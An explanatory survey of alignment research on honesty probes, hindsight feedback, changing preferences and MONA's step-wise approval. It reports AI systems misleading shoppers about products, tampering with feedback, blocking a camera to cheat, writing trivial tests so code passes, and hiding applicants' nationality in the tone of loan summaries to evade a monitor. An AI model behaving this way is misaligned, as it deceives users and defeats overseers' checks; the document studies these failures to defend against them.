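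The agent could confess to the installer's rater that it had discarded error messages, and she could confirm this from a list of commands. But if she then prefers the other trajectory and developers train on her choice, the agent loses reward for confessing. The scheme depends on keeping the two rewards separate, so it is better suited to measuring how often an agent misbehaves than to improving the comparisons used to train it. Barak and colleagues likewise describe confessions as a way to report misalignment rather than prevent it.

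The word-count test doesn't rule out that the model is a human simulator, since the judge could check an admission by counting the words. If a robot chips a dish out of view, though, a judge with only the video has no more reason to accept an honest admission than a denial.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates honesty training from the model's tasks more strictly. It trains an "honest persona" in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that is switched off while the model works, so the training can't change how the model does its tasks. The same paper describes an experiment by Li and colleagues (2025), who trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions and found that the models also became more likely to admit hidden objectives.

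### Lie detectors and the facts behind the lie

The model still determines what a confession includes. According to *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), detectors that rely on a model's account of its own deception generalise poorly to other kinds of deception and can't recover a fact that the model leaves out. The paper's method reads internal activity to find which of several answers the model recognises. This is more useful to a rater than a warning to distrust the installer's log, because the recognised answer might show her that CUDA failed.

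Probes that detect lying can score very well on staged lies. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced a probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on Llama 3.3 70B. In role-playing scenarios, the probe had an AUROC of 0.963 and caught 86.7% of deceptive answers at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary ones.

Other results are less encouraging. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which favours more complex probes, says that comparisons between probes and monitors that only read a model's output have given mixed results. It also cites a test on models with a hidden goal in which probes were ineffective. The lie-detector paper cites an attack that altered a model's activity so that the harmful behaviour continued but probes caught none of it.

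*AgentDecept* (2026) points out that detecting deception differs from detecting truth, because deception depends on what the agent observed and the context in which it reported. It trains separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation. The installer's silent log would count as concealment. But the robot hand made no report, and its policy may have had no internal sign of deception to detect. In such a case, a rater needs a probe for whether the fingers are touching the ball.

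### Planted facts and simple facts

In the experiments with the highest scores, researchers usually planted the hidden fact. Mallen and colleagues invented Bob's mistakes, and Roger and colleagues wrote the templates for stealing the diamond. In a particularly clear case, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025). The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. They recovered it both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity.

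The way researchers plant a fact can make it easier to find. The best probe on the quirky models recovered 76% of the gap when the researchers trained only a small adapter and 69% when they retrained the whole model. The wording of the questions mattered more for some methods. On one model, CCS recovered 67% of the gap when all the questions followed one template and none of it when they followed several. In the study of time-limited raters, a kind of probe that works on planted flaws largely failed on flaws that RLHF had produced.

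Censored language models avoid part of this problem because their developers, not the experimenters, trained them to withhold certain facts. Researchers call them a natural testbed for this reason. But outsiders can still look up those facts, and no one could score the answers if they couldn't.

The facts in these experiments are also simple to express, such as whether the diamond is in the list, whether the sum is right, or what the secret word is. Models trained on human writing probably represent such facts much as people do, which is the case where ARC expected translation to be easiest. ARC's hardest counterexamples involve a predictor that describes the world in concepts no person has. Researchers would struggle to build a test for that case, because they would need to write down the correct answers first.

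## Rating outcomes in hindsight, and choosing whom to defer to

Raters can sometimes learn the hidden facts by waiting. Somebody will notice the chipped dish the next time they open the cupboard, and the installer's rater will find out that CUDA failed when she runs a program that needs it. If she waited until then to compare two runs, she wouldn't need a probe or a confession to know how they ended.

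In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on chatbots that advise customers. Real outcomes can take a long time to arrive and may harm people, so they had a language model simulate each outcome and then collected the rating. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

### A chatbot that helps people shop

In the main task, a customer chooses among three products and has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. A table lists eight features of each product, with some marked "not specified". Only the chatbot can read the table, so the customer has to ask it about the features. The researchers built similar tasks about restaurants and online courses.

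Each visit's score is its true value to the customer. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model, simulated the customers. It compared conversations in two shops and chose the shop with the more satisfactory service. With immediate feedback, it chose from the conversations alone, while with hindsight it was first told whether the purchased product met the customer's requirement. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons per task and used them to train smaller chatbots with either DPO or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains against a reward model.

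The table gives the shopping results for Llama 2 7B. Both scales run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | Customers' rating | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | hindsight, results simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average true value of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they required, since only that outcome has a negative value. They still gave the service close to the highest possible rating.

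In one conversation, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although the table didn't specify that model's resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $1,438 television, the cheapest that the table listed as 8K.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, both based on Llama 3 8B. Shoppers first rated the two about equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 to the one trained with hindsight. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the average ratings became 2.65 and 3.71. The true values were −0.16 and 0.43. The regret rate, measured by letting buyers return the product, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

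With the first chatbot, shoppers' immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with the true value of their decisions. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, and nobody spent their own money. The researchers also compared their simulated customer's judgments with those of 30 participants, and it agreed with the majority in all ten scenarios they tried. That is encouraging, but a simulator that agreed only 74% of the time would match the majority in all ten about once in twenty tries.

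The effects of training spread beyond shopping. On one test of whether a model can spot invented answers, Llama 3 8B scored 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback, and 58% after training with hindsight. A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), uses the same shopping data and other tests to measure models' indifference to truth, and finds that RLHF significantly increases it. The behaviours it tracks include *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements.

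### Why lying stops paying

A customer who doesn't yet know the result rates the chatbot by the value she expects her purchase to have, which Liang and colleagues call the *foresight value*. The installer's rater judged a silent log in the same way. Suppose the $1,010 television is worth 1 to her if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. If the chatbot says it does, she may be 95% sure, which gives the purchase an expected value of 0.9.

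Hindsight simulation replaces her beliefs with probabilities from a simulator that hasn't read the conversation. If the simulator gives the television a 20% chance of having 8K resolution, the purchase has an average value of −0.6, whatever the chatbot told her. Liang and colleagues stress that lying doesn't help the chatbot even when the simulator is wrong, because nothing the chatbot says affects the simulator's errors.

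This removes the incentive to lie about the product, but the simulator's errors still do harm. If the simulator wrongly gave the television a 90% chance, the purchase would look worth 0.8, and the chatbot would learn to recommend it. Someone still has to supply the facts, which the researchers did in these tasks by writing them into a table.

Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem about how long to wait. If a rater sees N steps of the consequences and chooses by the usual formula, the probability that she prefers A to B lies within

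σ(β(G(A) − G(B) ± γ^(N+1)(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ))),

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards possible in one step and γ discounts each later step. The term after ± is the most that the steps she hasn't seen could matter. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, it is 9 for N = 0, 3.1 for N = 10, and less than 0.05 for N = 50. A rater who waits long enough therefore chooses almost as if she had seen everything.

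The theorem assumes that each reward becomes clear to her when it occurs, and that her values stay the same while she waits.

### Results that never come out

The first assumption can fail even in a shop. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A, at $950, and option B, at $770, both had them. The chatbot trained with hindsight told her that only A met her requirement, so she bought it. The purchase was worth 770/950, or 0.81, by the researchers' formula, but she could not learn that she had overpaid, because in hindsight she found out only about the product she bought.

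Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, although what the chatbot said was false. They attribute this behavior to the limited hindsight, which they note might still encourage a chatbot to hide prices. In other runs, when they gave the simulated customer full information about the options, true value and ratings rose together.

Hindsight therefore helps when raters would eventually learn the facts anyway. Most people will eventually find out that a television isn't 8K or that a driver doesn't work. But the owner of the SmartVault may never learn that a photograph has replaced her diamond, and the longer an AI can hide a problem, the longer she would have to wait before rating the outcome.

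### The paperclip advertisement

The second assumption, that her values stay the same, fails in a thought experiment from Christiano and colleagues. A person watches a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. Five years later she decides that paperclips are wonderful and spends her time making them. If we ask her how things turned out, she gives the highest possible rating.

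She isn't missing any facts about the paperclips, so waiting longer or showing her more evidence wouldn't change her answer. She also wouldn't notice anything wrong if she reviewed how she reached it. ARC calls this *subtle manipulation*. Narrow elicitation, which covers only questions that people already understand, can't detect it, because it can't distinguish a clever plan that works for incomprehensible reasons from random noise.

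Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a more ordinary example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and feeling content, an outcome that would have horrified her when she gave the instruction.

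The shopping chatbots could in principle do something similar. Liang and colleagues don't give the simulator the conversation, but the customer who gives the rating took part in it. If a chatbot persuaded her that 8K resolution doesn't matter, she could give the chatbot a good rating even after learning that her television lacked it. The experiments were unlikely to reveal this because the researchers fixed each customer's requirement in advance.

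### Judging before or after

*Foresight evaluation* means judging an action from predictions before anyone takes it, while *hindsight evaluation* means judging it after its consequences have occurred. The SmartVault uses some of each. Its predictor learns from what happened after past actions, but people judge a plan from the predicted video, before the AI carries it out.

Asking people to judge a plan before the AI carries it out protects them from the advertisement. Someone who sees a prediction that she will spend her life making paperclips can reject the plan while she still finds the idea absurd. If the AI carried out the plan first and asked her afterwards, training would favour whichever plans made her easiest to please.

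However, foresight evaluation also preserves whatever preferences people have at the start. Carroll and colleagues show both problems with Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. By his initial values, the first exposure is worth −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. If we add up his ratings as he gives them, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so for any run longer than two steps the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If we judge by his initial preferences instead, the AI leaves him alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, under the same rule the AI shows him conspiracy theories forever.

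The mathematics doesn't determine which Bob to trust. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe influence that looks desirable, such as an AI introducing Bob to a difficult subject that he comes to love. They compare eight ways to define what an AI should maximise when preferences change. Each one either rewards some influence that people would object to or is so cautious that it would have the AI do nothing in many situations.

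### Decoupled feedback

*Decoupled feedback* comes from a judge whom the evaluated action or outcome couldn't have influenced. One way to get it is to have the judge evaluate the action or outcome in advance. Another is to use the judgment of someone in a hypothetical world where the AI did something else.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, built a version for training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent gets feedback on the action it has just taken. If that action tampers with the feedback, the agent never receives an honest rating of it. Their agent therefore makes two independent choices at each step, an action a to take and an action k to ask about, and learns only from the answer about k. The feedback it receives is

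δ(k) + c(a),

where δ(k) is how much the supervisor approves of k and c(a) is the distortion that a causes.

Suppose the supervisor gives working a 1 and hacking a 0, but hacking adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. In ordinary training, hacking scores 10 and working scores 1. Now suppose a decoupled agent chooses the action it takes separately from the action it asks about, and hacks half the time. Hacking then adds an average of 5 to every rating, whichever action the agent asks about, so working averages 6 and hacking averages 5. The agent gradually stops hacking. In experiments in a simulated 3D world, the standard agents tampered with their feedback, while the decoupled agents didn't and still did their task well.

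The proof holds only if the distortion is the same for every question. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering don't meet this condition. The paperclip advertisement doesn't, because it raises the viewer's opinion of paperclips in particular. If showing the advertisement adds 10 only to ratings of the advertisement itself, an agent that shows it half the time gets an average of 5 for asking about it and 1 for asking about work. The agent then learns to show it more often. A fair rating of the advertisement has to come from somebody who hasn't seen it.

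### Hindsight creep

Present raters haven't seen the advertisement, but they may be unable to judge the future it leads to. A prediction for fifty years from now could include unfamiliar technologies, ideologies and customs. The people in it may look happy because their lives have gone well, or because something changed what they want. A rater who can't tell which will be tempted to rank the futures by how content everyone seems. Participants in the discussions of ELK call this *hindsight creep*. The rating still happens before the action, but it now depends on people whom the action may have manipulated.

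The observation can cause the same problem. If the predictor outputs a report that a future person will write about her life, rather than camera footage, present raters will have little to go on except her opinion. In the extreme case, the predictor outputs only the rating she would give, and foresight evaluation differs from hindsight evaluation only in when it happens.

An obvious fix is to ask the people in one predicted future about another. This separates the feedback from the future being rated, but those people could find the other world just as strange as we would. Alternatively, present raters could use AI critics and debates to understand the plan, and predict only a few well-defined results. They would not have to trust the people in the prediction, but the limits of critics and debates would apply again when nobody can show the rater the fact.

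### Choosing a person instead of a future

Christiano and colleagues suggest that people today should choose which near-future person to defer to, instead of scoring distant futures themselves. Judging whether some alien form of life matters morally, for example, may take concepts that nobody has yet. But a person can usually tell whether tomorrow's version of herself has eaten, slept and stayed out of danger, so she could leave the harder question to that version.

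They call this *indirect normativity*, because it defines what an AI should aim for by describing how to find someone fit to decide. They offer it as a rough sketch, mainly to argue that truthful answers to simple questions might be enough to guide a powerful AI.

Suppose Nora's AI must decide tonight whether to sell her diamond to a buyer who offers a complicated contract. She doesn't understand the contract, so the AI predicts what would happen in many possible worlds and works through a chain.

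1. Nora compares possible versions of herself tomorrow. In one world the AI locks the front door, and she sleeps well and eats breakfast. In another it leaves the door open, a burglar gets in, and she spends the night at a police station. She asks the reporter whether the first Nora is really as well as she looks on camera, and picks her. She makes no attempt to work out which Nora would make the better decision about the diamond.
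2. The AI predicts whom this second Nora would pick. She considers one version of herself who has spent the day with the buyer and another who has spent it with an independent lawyer. She asks the same kind of questions and picks the one who saw the lawyer.
3. The AI predicts whom that third Nora would pick. She chooses a version who has read the contract with the lawyer's notes and slept on it. This fourth Nora judges the actions that the AI could take tonight, and the AI takes the one she likes best.

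None of these days has happened, so Nora gets the decision tonight. ARC would run the chain for much longer, until the last person understood enough to have opinions about the distant future. Nora can also choose someone else, for example, if she expects to die soon or thinks another person would decide more wisely.

Each choice in the chain still depends on truthful answers about worlds that Nora can't visit. Delegation makes the questions easier, but a reporter that gave the answers she would believe could lead her to choose a version of herself who only looks safe.

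### Why the last judge looks at other worlds

The AI could instead ask the Nora in each predicted world how well things went there. Suppose selling the diamond is worth 4 to her and keeping it is worth 7, but the buyer is so charming that after a sale she would rate anything a 10. Selling then wins 10 to 7. If the fourth Nora, whom the buyer has never charmed, rates both worlds, keeping the diamond wins 7 to 4, and manipulating the people in a world no longer improves that world's score.

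The judge learns about the other worlds the way people learn about the SmartVault's plans, from predicted videos and the reporter's answers. ARC warns that her preferences may differ from those of everyone in the world she is judging. The arrangement also protects her only if nobody manipulated her before she became the judge, which depends on the earlier choices in the chain.

ARC proposes protecting those choices by using the fact that manipulation is rare unless somebody aims for it. Before watching any advertisement, Nora may not care which of a thousand she sees. Suppose that in 999 of the resulting worlds she would give a future full of paperclips a 0, and in one she would give it a 10. The average is 0.01, so the AI should reject that future even if she will actually see the advertisement that leads to the 10. Nobody needs to know how the advertisement works or even that it is manipulative.

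The average can also mislead. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people stay sane only in air much like ours, and slowly go mad in most other atmospheres without anyone noticing. An AI that averaged over every possible atmosphere would treat madness as the normal result of careful thought. Their proposal would therefore let the AI depart from the average when one situation is most like the conditions people are adapted to, though the AI would need good judgment about which conditions matter.

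### What the chain assumes

The proposal depends on safety being easy to recognise and not taking too many resources to provide. People must be able to live fairly normal lives while their AI pursues complicated plans on their behalf, and they must accept an AI that does only the basics until they have worked out what they want. These assumptions seem reasonable for food, sleep and protection from burglars. They are less clear for someone who relies on AI systems for her work, her news and all contact with her friends, since she may look healthy while her views change for reasons she wouldn't endorse.

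Small errors must also not accumulate. If each choice has a 1% chance of going wrong in a way that no later person repairs, a chain of 100 choices avoids such errors only 37% of the time, and a year-long chain of daily choices less than 3% of the time. ARC answers that everyone already takes this risk, because each day's choices shape the person who makes the next day's. People using the chain could be just as cautious as they are now.

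That answer is fair but incomplete, because the chain adds another danger. Nora picks her favourite from many candidates, and the top candidate may rank first because someone made her look trustworthy. ARC notes this risk of adverse selection in a footnote and suggests that Nora could defer to a random member of a group instead of a single favourite.

The last main assumption is that the AI can answer counterfactual questions, such as what Nora would say next week if the AI locked the door tonight and sold the diamond tomorrow. Christiano and colleagues think any AI that plans far ahead must consider such questions at least implicitly. But getting explicit answers may take more than a solution to ELK, especially when the answers depend on what other people or AIs might have done. They say it is fairly plausible that this will remain an open problem.

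They think the AI would mostly need to know that a distant person wants to be alive and in control, without predicting her views in detail. It would then need to keep her safe and gather resources for her to use once she has decided what she wants. They hope that an AI as capable as its rivals could manage this, because a rival seeking power for itself also has to reason about how its future copies will use what it gains.

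### A dispute about how hard the choices are

One participant in the discussions argued that the chain doesn't avoid the difficulty of foresight evaluation, because somebody always has to compare worlds that she doesn't live in. If those worlds are complicated, she needs much the same help as a present rater judging a distant future. Without it, she will fall back on the opinions of the people in those worlds.

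Christiano replied that this was probably their biggest disagreement. He expects the necessary judgments to resemble the ones people make when they decide what to do tomorrow and trust tomorrow's self to decide about the day after. He would ask somebody in 2029 whether a person's life in 2030 is going well, because he doesn't expect to be able to tell by looking at her himself. He would already have relied on somebody in 2028 to confirm that 2029 was going well. He admits that this is a bit scary, but thinks it is no worse than the way people already steer their lives. He thinks people's reasoning doesn't have to improve as fast as AI does, because the AI can protect them while they take their time.

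Who is right depends on whether people will have that time. If a capable AI can shield them from sudden change, each step is small and Christiano's comparison with ordinary life holds. If they have to accept new technology quickly to keep up with others, even next year's world may be too strange for them to judge.

Christiano also imagines something closer to a whitelist, in which people decide in advance which influences they want, than to a process where they examine each action for signs of manipulation. He concedes that this may be hard for social influences, because people's views develop through argument with others who are competing to persuade them, some of whom will have AI advisers. He isn't very confident that people will make good choices about who they become, even if the AI does everything they ask.

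## Approving each step instead of comparing whole trajectories

The last person in Nora's chain judges the actions that her AI could take tonight. In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed that an AI could take all its direction from judgments like this, and called such an AI an *approval-directed agent*. The agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if she thought about it for a few hours, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

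Approving each step applies foresight evaluation to single actions. The overseer considers the later effects she expects an action to have, but the agent cannot earn more reward from what the trajectory later appears to show.

In the CUDA example, the rater saw only finished logs. An overseer who rates actions sees the command before it runs, including the part that discards errors, and has no reason to prefer it to the same command with normal logging. Developers could get some of this benefit by showing the rater the commands when she compares whole runs. Approval also helps when the overseer can see a step but doesn't understand its purpose, because the agent gets no reward for a step that helps only later, in a way she hasn't foreseen.

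The drawback is that the agent acts only on ideas that also look good to the overseer. An approval-directed chess player makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. Christiano accepted this because he expected mistakes to do less harm. He argued that an overseer who rates actions carelessly gets a half-hearted agent, whereas an agent with the wrong goal works against its users and has a reason to hide it.

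### Comparing two actions as a game

Christiano found it hard to rate an action on its own, because the right rating depends on what else the agent could have done. In *Optimizing with comparisons*, he replaces ratings with a function C(a, a′) that compares two actions and returns a value between −1 and 1. The value is positive if the overseer thinks a is better than a′ and negative if she thinks a is worse, so swapping the actions reverses the sign.

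Two copies of the agent then play a zero-sum game, in which whatever one copy gains, the other loses. One proposes a and receives C(a, a′), while the other proposes a′ and receives C(a′, a). A model that predicts the overseer's comparisons can supply the payoffs, much as a reward model supplies scores.

If an overseer's comparisons come from consistent scores, both copies learn to propose the action with the highest score. But people's comparisons can be circular. Suppose the overseer is deciding what the robot should do with the dirty dishes. She prefers washing them by hand to using the dishwasher, the dishwasher to soaking them, and soaking them to washing them by hand. She thinks hiding them in the cupboard is worse than any of these.

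| Payoff C(a, a′) for proposing a | a′: wash by hand | a′: dishwasher | a′: soak | a′: hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: wash by hand | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| a: dishwasher | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| a: soak | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| a: hide | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |

A copy that always made the same proposal would lose, because the other copy could learn to propose something that beats it. At equilibrium, each copy proposes washing by hand 40% of the time, the dishwasher 40% and soaking 20%. Against this mixture, soaking gains 0.4 × 0.4 from washing and loses 0.4 × 0.4 to the dishwasher, so it averages 0. Washing and the dishwasher also average 0, and hiding averages −0.9, so neither copy can do better by changing its proposals.

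At equilibrium, the agent never takes an action that another action reliably outperforms. If it sometimes takes x, then for any alternative y, x does better than y against some third action. Christiano considers this basically enough to make him happy with an AI's behaviour. He claims only that training will reach the equilibrium if it converges.

The guarantee is about the overseer's opinions, so it doesn't protect her from being wrong about facts she can't see. If she wrongly believed the dishes were clean, putting them in the cupboard could win every comparison.

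Christiano also thought that C could usually be +1 or −1, but an example from his 2014 proposal suggests that this could lead an agent to take dangerous risks. An agent has to choose between crossing a bridge and taking a detour. It thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and it expects the overseer to know whether it will. If the payoff is +1 for a safe crossing and −1 for a collapse, the expected payoff of crossing is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so the agent crosses. Suppose instead that the overseer rates a safe crossing as only 0.005 better than the detour and a collapse as 0.995 worse. The expected payoff is then 0.99 × 0.005 − 0.01 × 0.995 = −0.005, so the agent takes the detour.

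### MONA's training objective

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned approval into a training method and tested it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose, in each state s_i, the action a that maximises

r(s_i, a) + E[Σ γ^(j−i) r(s_j, a_j)], summed over all later steps j.

This is the reward for the action plus the expected rewards for everything that follows, with γ discounting later ones. MONA drops the sum and maximises

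r_I(s_i, a) + r_A(s_i, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The training is short-sighted, but the overseer can look as far ahead as she likes. But she must not base her approval on what happened after the action.

MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two coordinated steps. It doesn't prevent a single bad action from earning a high reward.

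### Blocking the camera

The clearest test is Camera Dropbox, a small simulated world where an agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the other end of the bottom row points towards the hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 per step. The run ends when the camera detects a box going in or after 50 steps.

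An agent in view of the camera can therefore earn only one reward. But it can block the camera's view by pushing one box into the bottom row, push the other box into the hole unseen, and then push in the first box too.

Suppose, for illustration, that the intended solution takes 6 steps and the trick takes 14. The ordinary agent learns the trick as follows:

1. The last push earns 1, so the state just before it is valuable.
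2. Training passes this value back to the earlier moves, less 0.01 for each step, and adds another 1 at the push that puts the first box in.
3. The move that blocks the camera earns nothing itself, but it inherits the value of both later rewards.
4. At the start, the trick is worth 2 − 0.14 = 1.86 and the intended solution is worth 1 − 0.06 = 0.94, so the agent heads for the camera.

For the MONA agent, the researchers computed an ideal policy using a reward of +1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. The approval for a move is how well this policy would do from the resulting state. A direct move leaves the agent 5 steps from finishing, so its approval is 0.95. If a move towards blocking the camera leaves the agent 8 steps from finishing, its approval is only 0.92.

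| First move | What ordinary training counts | What MONA counts |
|---|---|---|
| Towards pushing a box straight into the hole | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Towards blocking the camera | 1.86 | 0.91 |

The overseer doesn't have to know that blocking the camera allows cheating. She sees this only as a detour, and no later reward makes up for the lost time.

MONA's protection comes from the approval of these early moves. If an agent started with the camera blocked, one box already in the hole and the other beside it, the formula would still favour pushing the second box in, because that reward is immediate.

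In the experiments, the MONA agent did not learn to block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues also trained agents to look several steps ahead, and cheating became more common as this *horizon* grew. When the approval had random errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. But even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without cheating.

The same contrast appeared with neural networks. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from DeepMind's released data. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% for the MONA agent. These figures come from the original runs, so they aren't an independent replication.

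MONA also worked when the agent began training with a policy of always cheating. The agent stopped cheating in about as many steps as a new agent took to learn the intended behaviour. This suggests that MONA changes which behaviour training rewards and doesn't merely keep the agent from discovering how to cheat.

The experiment's main weakness is that the approval came from a policy that already did exactly what the designers wanted. The experiment shows that an agent trained with MONA follows good approval instead of a misleading reward, but not how an overseer could give good approval on a task that nobody knows how to do.

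### Easy tests and coded loan summaries

Farquhar and colleagues used weaker overseers in two tasks for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024. Each task had only two steps.

In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether they covered the problem. The program's reward depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed.

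After about 500 rounds of training, the ordinary agent had learned to write trivial tests. When asked to write a program to sort a list, it repeated one test ten times, using a list already in order, and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The MONA agent's measured reward was lower, but its programs did much better on tests the researchers had held back.

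In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of the researchers, explained why MONA worked here. Filan pointed out that trivial tests can be correct, so an overseer who checked only correctness would approve of them as much as thorough ones. Lindner answered that the scoring model probably also gave higher scores to more thorough tests, although nobody had instructed it to. He added that even without this, the model being trained would have had no incentive to move towards trivial tests. The researchers did not test an overseer that rewarded only correctness.

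MONA therefore removes the reward for preparing a trick, but doesn't by itself penalise the preparation. If the overseer is indifferent to the preparation, whether the model does it depends on its existing tendencies.

In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

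The ordinary agent scored higher than this without alerting the monitor, by encoding nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the finances of one Welsh applicant, who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, favourably. When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", the agent warned that she had "very little disposable income". The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference to its decisions.

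The monitor probably did not cause the agent to use a code. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality, and the ordinary agent still concealed nationality. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention it before this training began.

### Why grading each step isn't enough

In both tasks, the ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same scores for each step. They differed only in whether a later reward could reinforce an earlier action. This distinguishes MONA from *process supervision*, in which people or models grade each step of reasoning, such as each line of a maths solution.

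Grading each step helps a rater locate a mistake, but standard reinforcement learning still adds up the rewards from later steps, so an agent can learn a sequence of steps that each look acceptable but together produce a misleading result. The loan summaries passed the monitor's check at the first step and received their extra reward at the second.

Ordinary RLHF for a chatbot is already close to MONA when people rate one reply at a time. MONA matters more for agents that take many actions before anyone judges the result.

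### Where the approval comes from

Testing what an action leads to is an obvious way to improve approval, but it can bring the cheating back. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan experiment. They gave each summary to a separate model that stayed fixed during training, and used the reward for that model's decision as approval. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the other model.

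They treat this as a warning about hindsight feedback, such as the simulated outcomes that Liang and colleagues used for shopping chatbots. But the loan decision-maker read the agent's summary, whereas the shopping simulator never saw what the chatbot had said. So the result most directly shows that approval is unsafe when the agent can influence whoever produces the outcome.

Asking a stronger predictor has a similar problem. If the overseer consulted a prediction market, traders might notice the code in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward. She would then approve the summary without knowing why it worked. Farquhar and colleagues expect the best source will often be the overseer's own prediction of how useful an action is, made without seeing what follows.

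Approving each step limits what the agent can learn. If the approval for an action equals how well an expert would do afterwards, MONA provably does at least as well as the expert, measured by the task's reward. If the approval reflects perfect play, MONA plays perfectly too. But a weaker overseer gives low approval to good actions she doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. MONA would probably not have learned that move from their approval.

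Heath tried to learn the approval in Camera Dropbox instead of computing it from an ideal policy. He trained one classifier to predict whether a run would go as intended and another to predict whether the agent would cheat, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This result gives little evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and he points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. His method also needs example runs labelled as cheating or not. Those labels are easy to get in a simulated grid, but a rater cannot tell whether the agent cheated when the camera is blocked.

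### Facts hidden inside a single step

Suppose the dinner-table robot proposes to put a serving dish in the cupboard. If the overseer doesn't know that the dish is chipped, she approves, as she would for any clean dish. MONA can't help, because she is missing a fact about the present. If one attempted grasp counted as a step, an overseer would approve the robot hand's hovering for the same reason.

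Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever approves its current step. The overseer therefore still needs what Christiano called informed oversight, at least for each step. They argue that single-step cheating is easier to find and fix, because the agent has fewer ways to cheat and less opportunity to reach situations that people don't understand. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that just listed the expected answer to each test, but a penalty on long programs was enough to discourage this.

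An overseer can also be wrong about the future she imagines. Filan put to Lindner an objection that Richard Ngo had raised in 2020. In Ngo's example, an AI writes a book and a person approves or rejects each paragraph. She reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book selling well, and approves it, without realising that the book will be propaganda for AI. The agent receives no later reward, but her approval has already rewarded a misleading long-term plan.

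Lindner argued earlier in the interview that a bad plan would have to look at least as good to her as an honest one at every stage, and that the first plans an AI tries probably wouldn't. This expectation is reasonable for a clumsy trick such as blocking a camera, but much less reassuring for an AI that has become good at making plans look attractive.

### How long a step should be

MONA's protection depends on where one step ends and the next begins. If the programming model wrote its tests and its program in a single step, the reward for passing the tests would apply to both, and training would again reward trivial tests.

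Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately, but much shorter than an agent would need to do unacceptable harm. If blocking the view in Camera Dropbox took several boxes, training could safely look further ahead. But developers usually won't know how many actions a hidden trick needs.

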